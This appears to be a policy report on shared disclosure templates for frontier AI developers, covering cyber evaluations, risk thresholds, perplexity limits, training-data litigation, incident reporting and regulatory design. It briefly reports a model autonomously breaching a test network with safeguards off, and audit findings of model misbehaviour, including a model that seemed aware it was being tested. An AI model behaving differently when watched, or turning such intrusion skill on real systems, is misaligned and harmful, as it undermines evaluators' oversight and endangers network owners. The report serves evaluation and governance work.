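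Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The results are alarming, and three conditions affect how to interpret them.

| Condition | Value in this test | What a reader might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Anyone with the public model could do this |
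| Active defenders | None | The model can get past a security team |
| Starting access | More than intended, because of a setup error | The model can do this from the intended starting point |

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in the public version. Testing with safeguards off was the right way to measure what the model can do, which is what OpenAI's Critical level is about, but it wouldn't measure the risk from the released product. A template should therefore record which safeguards were on for each result, and a validator could warn anyone who used a safeguards-off score as evidence about the product.

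A metadata template needs more than one field to describe a test with "no defenders". The AI Security Institute says its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy, a later range, has better security controls but still no security team. A model that moved through the network without setting off alerts would get the same result as one that set off all of them, although a real company might stop the second within minutes.

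Starting access is the condition a template designer would be most likely to miss. The institute's earlier ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network, so even a correct setup skips a difficult part of a real attack. In Zero Energy, the models accidentally had a further head start. Testers might have entered the intended access in a fixed field before anyone noticed the mistake. They also need a free-text field for departures from the plan and a way to correct old records. The error probably matters less for the comparison with Sol, assuming Sol had the same head start and still failed.

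Conditions quickly disappear in news coverage. Constantin (2026) mentions in the summary of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the safeguards were off, but the headline includes none of the three conditions. Headlines have to be short, and a template can't change that, but it could give journalists and regulators a single place to check the conditions.

The result still matters under these conditions, because the same model family went from no successes to complete success on a network that nobody had designed to be beatable. The institute concluded that this supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Irregular's finding that Astra solved no Elite challenges doesn't contradict that conclusion, because FrontierCyber tests the discovery of unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while Zero Energy tests a whole attack on a simulated network.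 The two tests mainly address different halves of OpenAI's definition.

### Would shared levels be falsely precise?

If regulators replaced the companies' levels with a single scale from 1 to 5, people would rank models by it. Two models at level 3 would look equally dangerous, even if one was rated for helping novices and the other for helping experts. The crosswalk above supports this objection to a single scale, since even the closest pair of thresholds differs in the weapons covered, the baseline and the safeguards they trigger.

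Tying the levels to test scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a threshold that looks exact could still give different results depending on the answer format. If a shared level began at 40% on the virology test, both o1 and o3 would reach it on the easier version, but only o3 would reach it on the version that requires every correct answer. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh several kinds of evidence together without fixed cut-offs, because the science of testing is still young.

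Outsiders can sometimes check a company's risk rating even when the company wrote its own scale. The AI Security Institute could assess OpenAI's rating because OpenAI had published a written definition of Critical, and it didn't need Anthropic or Google DeepMind to use the same one. But separate scales prevent comparison across companies. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether Google DeepMind would have treated Astra's results as more or less serious than OpenAI did, or whether one company is consistently more lenient than the others.

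On balance, the objection is a good argument against a shared scale but not against shared fields. Companies could keep their own level names and still record the actor, weapon, baseline, harm and trigger in common terms. A published crosswalk could then grade how well the companies' levels match, with "close" and "partial" as normal grades. This is less convenient than a single number, but a regulator could see that two companies had set different baselines and ask why.

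Reed and colleagues also suggest a modest way to make the judgements themselves easier to check. Before testing, a company would publish a list of the kinds of evidence that would lead it to assign a higher risk rating. It could revise the list later and wouldn't have to follow it mechanically. But if the evidence appeared and the rating stayed the same, the company would have to explain why.

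## Where would developers resist common vocabularies, and how good are their reasons?

Shared fields make it easier for outsiders to ask why one company's answers differ from a competitor's. Developers therefore have an interest in objecting to a template, though their objections can still be right. A developer may object to publishing a fact at all, or only to publishing it in somebody else's terms. Trade secrecy can justify leaving a field empty, but it doesn't justify defining "training compute" differently from everyone else.

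A company's conduct is usually better evidence than its stated reasons. If it publishes a figure it had withheld as soon as doing so helps its argument, the figure was probably never that dangerous to release.

### Names, licences and intended uses

Developers have little reason to hide a model's name, release date or licence, but they sometimes resist the terms used to describe their models. Meta, for example, has called its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, says the licence doesn't qualify. If a template's licence field used that definition, Meta couldn't describe Llama there as open source, a term it uses in its marketing. The template's designers could avoid the dispute by asking whether anyone can download the weights, change them and sell products built on them.

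Publishing a record of each version is slightly harder to justify, because attackers might use a log of safeguard changes to decide when to try again. But Anthropic announced its change to Fable 5's biology safeguards, so a date and a one-line description seem safe enough.

Developers' main worry about a common vocabulary for intended uses is legal liability. In both the US and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A developer that picked "medical diagnosis" from a list of intended uses might bring its model under medical device rules, and a hospital could later cite the entry as a promise. Choosing "general assistance" would be much safer for the developer, but the hospital would learn almost nothing from it.

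This is a good reason to avoid the word "intended", but not to withhold facts about a model's uses. Developers already publish usage policies, and OpenAI publishes scores on health questions. A template could have fields for the uses the policy prohibits, the uses that need human review and the uses the developer has tested. A developer could fill these in without promising that the model is fit for a purpose.

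### Test settings

Companies have a motive to keep test settings vague, since clear settings can spoil a good ranking. According to *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, labs are under immense pressure to look best, and they choose slightly different ways to report results. One example is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@5 is 83%. Both figures are correct, but a template with a field for the number of attempts would show readers that the two aren't comparable.

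Developers can reasonably object to identical test conditions because each model may need its own set-up to do its best. The two versions of Claude Opus that did better in different scaffolds support this. This is a reason to let developers choose their settings, but they could still record their choices. If the scaffold is secret, the entry can give its name and version without its contents.

Developers have the weakest reasons to resist a common vocabulary for test settings, because they already publish many of these settings in footnotes and system cards. Tests for dangerous abilities are an exception, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help someone else do the same.

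### Compute and architecture

Companies' reasons for keeping their training methods secret seem mostly sincere. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential details that could speed up its competitors. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, which a company that mainly wanted to hide bad news would have removed first.

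Developers can also defend secrecy on public-interest grounds. If a company published a more efficient way to train models, every competitor could use it, including careless ones. That is a strong argument for keeping methods secret but a much weaker one for withholding totals, since a competitor can't copy a model just by knowing how much compute was used to train it.

Anthropic has shown that it can disclose some of this when it wants to. In early December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is in effect a very wide bracket, but it was still informative because McCandlish said that outsiders often overestimate the figure. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower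 a common legal threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. The figure supported that request by showing that capable models were falling below the existing threshold.

The same disclosure partly supports the complaint that terms become outdated quickly. Algorithms have improved so much that total compute is now a poor guide to what a model can do, and a threshold that seemed sensible a few years ago may miss frontier models. Architecture terms have the same problem. But the meaning of the number of operations hasn't changed, so it makes sense to keep that number in the template and put thresholds in a separate document that is easier to revise.

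Companies could also publish what share of their computing power goes to each use, instead of totals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies do this regularly and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Shares show a company's priorities without revealing its total computing power, but comparing them requires common categories. Work that makes a model follow instructions better could count as safety at one company and as capability at another.

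### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress for all developers (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, and lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and behave like an assistant.

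Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based partly on this measure, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He also published OpenAI's figures, though he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Claude 1, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, and Anthropic used other data and units. Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Because lower loss is better, putting both numbers in one column would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's first model was far better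 than one of the strongest models of 2026.

Even one company's curve may mix different units. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show this clearly. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

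| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

He also argues that a developer could easily make its loss worse on purpose, by changing how it finishes pretraining or adding a second training objective, without harming the final product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a bad figure loses the developer no revenue. To get a worse capability score, it would have to make its product worse or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, but subtler versions may be hard to tell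 from ordinary changes in training.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be less safe. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

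These are good arguments against a limit based on loss alone. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as part of a wider scheme, and Pachocki had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. The objections are much weaker against a template field for loss, because a developer has little reason to distort a figure if nothing depends on it. The template would also need to record the dataset, the unit and the stage of training. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set, and measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the effect of different tokenizers.

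Kaplan's preferred index isn't neutral yet either. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on it and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes the three-point lead hard to interpret.

### Data sources and the xAI lawsuit

Developers have so far resisted most strongly over training data. On 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline under California's AB 2013, xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued on constitutional grounds to stop the state from enforcing the law.

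| Claim | xAI's argument | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Disclosure would destroy the value of its datasets, which amounts to taking its property | xAI hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish |
| Compelled speech | The state is forcing it to speak, and exempts some security and military systems because it favours certain ideas | The summaries are factual information about a product |
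| Vagueness | Terms such as "dataset" and "data point" are unclear | The law requires only a high-level description |

In its complaint over California's training data law, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the supposed secrets include the sources, sizes and types of its data, and how the data serve the model's purpose. These details make up much of what any useful template would cover.

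On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training datasets can be trade secrets, but AI Law Wiki reports that he considered xAI's pleadings too general and hypothetical. He also found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech. He held that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win.

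xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the main claims remain undecided and developers still have to publish their summaries.

The outcome of xAI's lawsuit could affect any compulsory public template in the United States. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry that a broad ruling of this kind could endanger other disclosure laws. One of them, who supports California, expects xAI to lose.

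The trade-secret claim is partly convincing. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for an unusual dataset that a company found or paid for, but hard to believe for Common Crawl, which several competitors name in their EU summaries. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group on California's side, replies that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it got from other people. That reply is incomplete, because a careful selection of public material can itself be a trade secret, but it does suggest that the secret lies more in the selection and proportions than in the names of the sources.

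The claim is weaker still because OpenAI and Anthropic published California summaries without suing, and xAI published one too, in similarly broad terms. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face. xAI could answer that it is willing to publish a broad summary but doesn't know whether the state will accept one, and here its complaint about vagueness has some force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. California could answer her better with fixed fields and published ranges than with the law's twelve open-ended items.

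Copyright liability probably matters to developers at least as much as trade secrecy. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors over books from pirate libraries. After that, any company's lawyers would hesitate to publish a searchable list of sources. The worry is sincere, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because one purpose of the EU summaries is to help rights holders find out whether they have a claim.

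### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's code of practice is voluntary and has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission keeps the list of signatories, and the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the main companies that had not signed by January 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
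| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Meta's head of global affairs wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said that the parts it didn't sign would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. These complaints are weaker for the transparency chapter than for the rest of the code, because most fields in the chapter's form follow lists in the Act's annexes.

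The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign the code must demonstrate compliance with the law through other means, so refusing mostly gives them more freedom over the format. That freedom made little difference to the public training-data summaries, which the law requires from signatories and non-signatories alike. Meta's and xAI's summaries scored only slightly lower for transparency than Anthropic's.

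Developers may have signed the EU code of practice without being enthusiastic about it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. They also send most of the form's contents only to regulators and customers. Still, most large Western developers signed, which shows that they will accept fixed fields for compute, size and architecture if the public doesn't see the answers.

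### Risk levels

Companies defend their own risk levels partly because the science of testing is young, which is a fair reason. A common threshold could easily be wrong, and every developer would then make the same mistake. Companies also have a less creditable motive. A high rating can delay a release or stop development, and a company that writes its own definitions can change them to avoid one.

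OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence on whether it would resist common vocabularies. It gave Astra its own highest cyber rating, against its commercial interest, but it is also rewriting its framework now that its models are reaching that level. Its support for limits based on perplexity suggests it would give up some control over thresholds. However, Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki didn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit. If each company decides for itself, it keeps most of its control even if all companies use the same numerical limit.

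Neither reason is an argument against common fields beneath each company's own levels. A developer can reasonably say that nobody knows where to put the threshold for novices who want to build a weapon, but it should still know whether its own threshold concerns novices or experts.

### Incidents

Incident reports will probably meet the most resistance, because the company has to describe its own model doing harm or coming close to it. The report may identify a customer, reveal a flaw that attackers could use, or give a court evidence of negligence. The company can withhold customers' names permanently and details of a flaw until it has fixed the flaw. The fear of lawsuits is sincere, but accepting it as a reason for silence would leave the worst incidents unreported.

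The best objection is that common vocabularies would invite misleading rankings. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them. If one developer reviews a million sessions and finds 20 incidents, while another reviews 50,000 and finds four, the first has five times as many incidents but a quarter of the rate. A table of totals would make the more careful developer look worse, so the template should record how many sessions each developer reviewed and how it found each incident.

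Companies would also disagree about terms. One could file an event as a "training fault" and another could file it as "loss of control". Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. That is useful information, but it describes the cause rather than the event. Separate fields for the event, the harm and the suspected cause would let a company give its explanation without using it as the name of the incident.

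Regulators are already gathering information without a common form. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them report incidents. Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to pick the mildest term in a controlled vocabulary.

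### Complying without informing

A developer that dislikes a field can usually fill it in without saying much, which may be a bigger problem than open refusal. Financial regulators have seen this in the custom tags that companies add to their reports, and AI developers have already done it in several ways.

| Method | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "other" | OpenAI's answer on commercially licensed data | A required explanation |
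| Giving a vague but valid value | "Common Crawl", with no release named | A required version |
| Using a home-made term | Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index | A link to the nearest public measure, with the differences |
| Reading the question narrowly | OpenAI's "no" on conversations with "the model" | A clearer question, with examples of borderline cases |

None of these examples proves bad faith. Anthropic may have good technical reasons for its own version of the index, and people also choose "other" when a list lacks the right term. The list probably needs another entry if half of all developers choose "other", but somebody should ask why if only one does.

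A developer can also give different answers on two forms to what looks like the same question. OpenAI's California summary says the company began collecting data around 2018, but its EU summary for Astra gives a scraping period that starts in 2013. The two answers may be consistent, but a reader with only one of the forms wouldn't know that the dates need explaining.

A rough way to judge developers' motives is to compare how precisely they report different facts. They report benchmark scores to a tenth of a percentage point but describe their training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". The EU template allows that answer, so the regulator is partly to blame. Vague answers can also spread, because a company that names the websites in its training data takes on legal risk that its competitors avoid by listing only "kinds of site".

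### Protecting real secrets

Brackets work well for numbers if the boundaries are well chosen. If each bracket's upper limit is about three times its lower limit, competitors learn the figure only to within a factor of three, but readers can still see large differences. The boundaries need regular review, because readers can't compare frontier models that all fall in the same bracket. Brackets do little for names, since a company either used a dataset or didn't.

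A fixed list of reasons for withholding would suit most other fields, and might include trade secret, security risk, supplier contract, legal dispute and not measured. METR's report on Anthropic is a good model. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, although METR says some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

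Coded reasons are weak because a developer can select "trade secret" without justifying it. Judge Bernal's approach would help, because he wanted specific evidence of a secret instead of a general claim. A template could require the company to tell an auditor what harm it expects from disclosure and when the secret will expire. Training compute for a three-year-old model probably deserves less protection than the same figure for one released last week.

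Confidential filing is the strongest answer to developers' concerns about trade secrets, because a company can usually give a secret to a regulator without losing legal protection for it. The EU's form already works this way for exact compute and parameter counts. A regulator that holds all developers' figures in the same units can compare them and publish a summary.

Confidential filing requires buyers, researchers and rights holders to trust someone else's reading of evidence they can't see. An outside evaluator may also depend on the company for future access. Confidential filing therefore suits exact compute figures, unusual datasets and unfixed flaws, but not test settings, which the public needs to interpret scores the company has already advertised.

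A free-text note beside each code is the easiest remedy, and every field should probably allow one. OpenAI could have answered "no" about conversations with the model and added in the note that Astra had no users before its release. But lawyers may fill the notes with standard wording, and software may ignore them. To prevent this, a comparison tool could show a warning beside any value with a note, and not rank two answers until somebody has read both.

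## What rules and institutions would a shared template need?

The closest precedent for a compulsory template for frontier developers is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), the machine-readable format in which companies listed on US stock markets publish their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, began phasing in the requirement in 2009, starting with the largest companies. Companies have published in this format for more than a decade, even though they often have reasons to make bad results hard to find, but its record is mixed.

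### Standard tags and home-made tags

In XBRL, a company tags each figure in its accounts with a concept from a standard list. The file also stores the details a reader needs to interpret each figure.

| Part of the record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Concept | Revenues |
| Company | The company's SEC number |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 4,200,000,000 |

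The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that also writes US accounting rules, maintains the list, which has more than 10,000 concepts. Companies now put the tags inside the same web page that people read. Frontier developers could tag a system card the same way instead of keeping a separate record that might contradict it.

If no concept fits, a company can define its own tag, called an extension. Software can read a figure tagged this way but can't match it to anything in another company's accounts. Extensions have often made up between a tenth and a fifth of the tags in a filing, though counts vary by year and by whether they include footnotes. In 2014 the SEC's staff reported that the use of extensions was falling among large companies but not among smaller ones.

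Many extensions were unnecessary. In 2011, Roger Debreceny and colleagues found that about 40% of the extensions in a sample of early filings duplicated a concept already on the list. In 2015, Sandip Dhole and colleagues found that accounts became less comparable after the rule, partly because of extensions. That result is tentative because the rule arrived just after the financial crisis, which disrupted companies' accounts in other ways.

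The early filings also had many plain mistakes. In about a quarter of the first batch, Debreceny and colleagues found figures that didn't add up as the tags required, often because someone had entered a number with the wrong sign. Hui Du and colleagues later counted 4,260 errors across 4,532 filings, an average of just under one per filing. Companies made fewer errors as they gained experience.

European regulators have a good rule for extensions, the tags that companies create themselves. A company must usually link each one to the closest broader concept on the standard list, so software can at least place the figure in the right broad category. An AI template could copy this rule for measures that developers create themselves, such as Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, compared with thousands of listed companies, so one person could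 read every extension and ask about any unusual ones.

The analogy with financial reporting fails on measurement. American accountants had decades of common rules before companies began tagging figures. Two companies that use the revenue tag also follow the same rules on when a sale counts, and auditors check their accounts. Nobody has written such rules for hallucination rates, so two developers could use the same tag for different measurements.

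An AI template therefore has to include information that accountants can leave to accounting rules. A revenue figure needs little more than a company, a period and a unit, while a test score also needs the test conditions, such as the question set, tools and grader. Release dates and licences are more like accounting figures, and developers could tag them almost immediately.

### What three state laws require

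California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documentation. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties under the Illinois law start a year later.

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.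 They must also publish a framework that explains how they set risk thresholds and choose safeguards.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the public report | None | None | "Machine-readable" for risk summaries, with no schema named |
| Who could prescribe one | Probably only the legislature | The state's new AI office | Not stated in the clause |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
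| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's legislators seem to have wanted more standardization than their law requires. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. But a developer can comply by putting the required information, such as intended uses, anywhere in a system card. An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

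A California agency can't easily fix this either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, legislators removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power from the final bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, but only on who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model.

New York is the most promising of the three. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law gives the new office broad power to make rules, including extra requirements for reporting or publication. The office could probably require a template without a new law.

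The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to requiring a shared template, since it says large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act's definitions don't include "machine-readable", so a company might argue that an ordinary web page or PDF is enough. Even under a strict reading, each company would use its own file format and field names. The clause still gives someone a reason to publish a schema before the first reports arrive.

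This gap between requiring documents and specifying them is not new. In 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, compared eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*. It found that most gave little detail on what the documents should contain or what form they should take, and it urged standards bodies to make common documents a priority.

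The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another weakness. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell below it, so they may not be frontier models under the three laws. This is uncertain because the laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's figures may not. California's first recommendations on the definition are due by January 2027. Whoever requires a template should define its scope some other way, perhaps by revenue and general capability, or the template could miss some of the models people most want to compare.

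*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should let them design their safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed. Disclosure gives them evidence for writing better rules later.

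A template fits this argument because evidence is easier to learn from when every company reports it in the same form. Ziosi and her co-writers say that California still has choices to make, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. They expect those early choices to shape how the state manages risk for years, which is a reason to settle on common fields now.

California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from 18 November that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development. These are proposals, but if the state set safety standards, it would have a reason to specify how companies report against them.

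### Who should look after the terms?

Somebody has to own the template after its first version, and each of the likely candidates has a serious weakness.

| Custodian | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | NIST, then ISO and IEC | Formal process that governments trust | Slow, and the result is voluntary |
| Regulator | New York's AI office | Can make the template compulsory | Few staff, and authority over one place |
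| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum | Knows what companies can supply | Members choose terms for their own reports |
| Open research coalition | The group behind Every Eval Ever | Quick, and open to outsiders | No power over companies, uncertain funding |

New York's AI oversight office shows how few staff a regulator can have. It made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). By November it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's Attorney General had set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Such an office could adopt an existing vocabulary but would struggle to write and maintain its own.

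The industry forum is the riskiest choice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members' engineers would be very useful on a drafting committee. But if the member companies controlled the list of terms, they could leave out the ones that embarrass them, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from a reasonable technical decision.

In financial reporting, FASB maintains the list of concepts, and the SEC decides each year whether to accept the new version. A similar arrangement would probably suit AI. A research coalition would draft and maintain the terms, and regulators would require a particular numbered version. Developers would be members of the coalition but would not hold a majority. NIST, which already has a draft template, could publish the stable parts as a standard.

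The coalition would need steady funding. Since 2002, US law has funded FASB through a fee on listed companies, so no single company can punish it by withdrawing support. New York already pays for its AI office with fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A small part of such a fee could pay for a vocabulary, since a few editors and a software engineer would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

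### Adding, changing and retiring terms

Anyone should be able to propose a term, including developers, testers, journalists and rights holders. A proposal would need a definition, an example that fits, a borderline example that doesn't, and a link to a broader term. Editors would then accept it, reject it or suggest an existing term, and publish their reasons. Developers can't wait months for a decision when a release is days away, so they should be able to use a provisional term at once, with a warning label until the editors decide.

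Retiring a term takes as much care as adding one. SPDX, a software standard with a widely used list of licences, once used "GPL-2.0" for code under version 2 of a common open-source licence, and "GPL-2.0+" where the developer also allowed later versions. Readers who saw "GPL-2.0" couldn't tell whether somebody had ruled out later versions or just named the licence. SPDX introduced "GPL-2.0-only" and "GPL-2.0-or-later" and deprecated both old identifiers, but kept them on the list so that old records still make sense.

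The example also shows the limits of automatic updates. Software can replace terms that have formally only been renamed, as SPDX's two were, but where somebody had used "GPL-2.0" loosely, a person had to find out which permission the developer had given. The same happens whenever editors split a term in two. A record should keep the term that the developer originally chose, along with the version of the vocabulary. Editors should never give an old identifier a new meaning, because readers would misinterpret old records without warning.

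Some parts of the template need to change faster than others. The definition of a release date could stay the same for a decade, which would help readers, but a list of agent scaffolds or attack types might need changes every month or two. Yearly revision works for accounting but would be too slow for those lists, since OpenAI released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. A sensible schedule might be to revise the core fields once a year and update the lists of terms whenever the editors approve changes.

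The usual objection to detailed rules is that the technology changes faster than the rules can. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a free-market think tank on the three state laws, argues on these grounds that compulsory transparency is the right starting point. The pace of change is also a good reason to keep the list of fields out of the statute. A law can require developers to use a template and say who approves new versions, while the template's editors keep the fields up to date.

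Regulators don't have to agree on everything, because a crosswalk can map the fields of one form to those of another. But some crosswalks work in only one direction. California requires both a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, while the EU's form accepts either. Software could fill in the EU's field from a California report, but often couldn't do the reverse. A developer that has to report to several regulators should record its answers in the most detailed form and use software to produce the simpler ones.

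Incident reports are the easiest place to start in the United States. All three states' reporting systems collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. These fields already make up most of a common form, although the two most informative, the reasons and the description, are free text. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Common codes for the kind of event and its suspected cause would help states notice when two of them had received reports of the same problem.

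A comparison would also have to account for different reporting deadlines. New York and Illinois will often receive a report within three days, when the company may still know very little, while California allows 15 days. The form should record the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report separately, and each correction should appear as a new version.

### Validation is not verification

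Validation checks whether an entry has the right form, and verification checks whether it is true. If a model answers 130 of 500 questions correctly (26%) but someone enters 62%, the validator accepts the score because 62% is a valid percentage. If the template also has a field for the number of correct answers, the software can calculate the percentage and reject the record.

That check catches typing errors but not lies, because a dishonest developer could also falsely enter 310 right answers. Readers need evidence to detect a lie, so the record could link to a log of all 500 answers, and anyone could then re-mark a sample. But a log of genuine answers doesn't show whether the questions were in the model's training data, so an outside tester has to run new questions for important claims.

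Developers can't publish logs of tests on biological weapons. They could instead publish a hash of each log and give the log itself to an auditor. A matching hash shows only that the log hasn't changed since release, so the auditor still has to judge whether the test was any good.

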